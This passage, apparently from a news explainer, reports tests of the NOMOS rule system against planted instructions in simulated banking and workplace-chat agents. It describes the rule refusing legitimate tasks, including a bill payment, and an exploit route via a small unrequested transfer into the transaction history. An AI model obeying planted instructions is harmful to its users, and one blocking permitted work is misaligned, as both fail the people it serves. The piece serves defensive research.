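Strict rules can make an agent nearly useless at some jobs. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on simulated personal assistants, using a rule that, with a few exceptions, let them act only on people, accounts and links the user had named. In banking, the rule reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 46.5 percent to zero. When there was no attack, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 79 to 71 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In a workplace chat system, the share of tasks completed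 without an attack fell from 90 to 14 percent.

The chat assistant did so badly because its job was to act on things it read, such as a link a colleague had posted, and the rule could not distinguish that link from one an attacker had planted. The banking assistant had the same problem when a user asked it to pay a bill stored in a file. The code refused this legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the file.

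A refund bot loses much less, because the shop's records already contain the order, the amount and the card. A travel company's bot that finds a new hotel for a stranded customer would lose more, since it has to choose among offers the customer hasn't seen.

Exceptions can restore some flexibility, but attackers can also exploit them. The banking rule allowed payments to anyone in the customer's transaction history. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could get into that history by sending the customer an unrequested payment. They did not test this, but a two-cent transfer like the one to the bunq customer might be enough.
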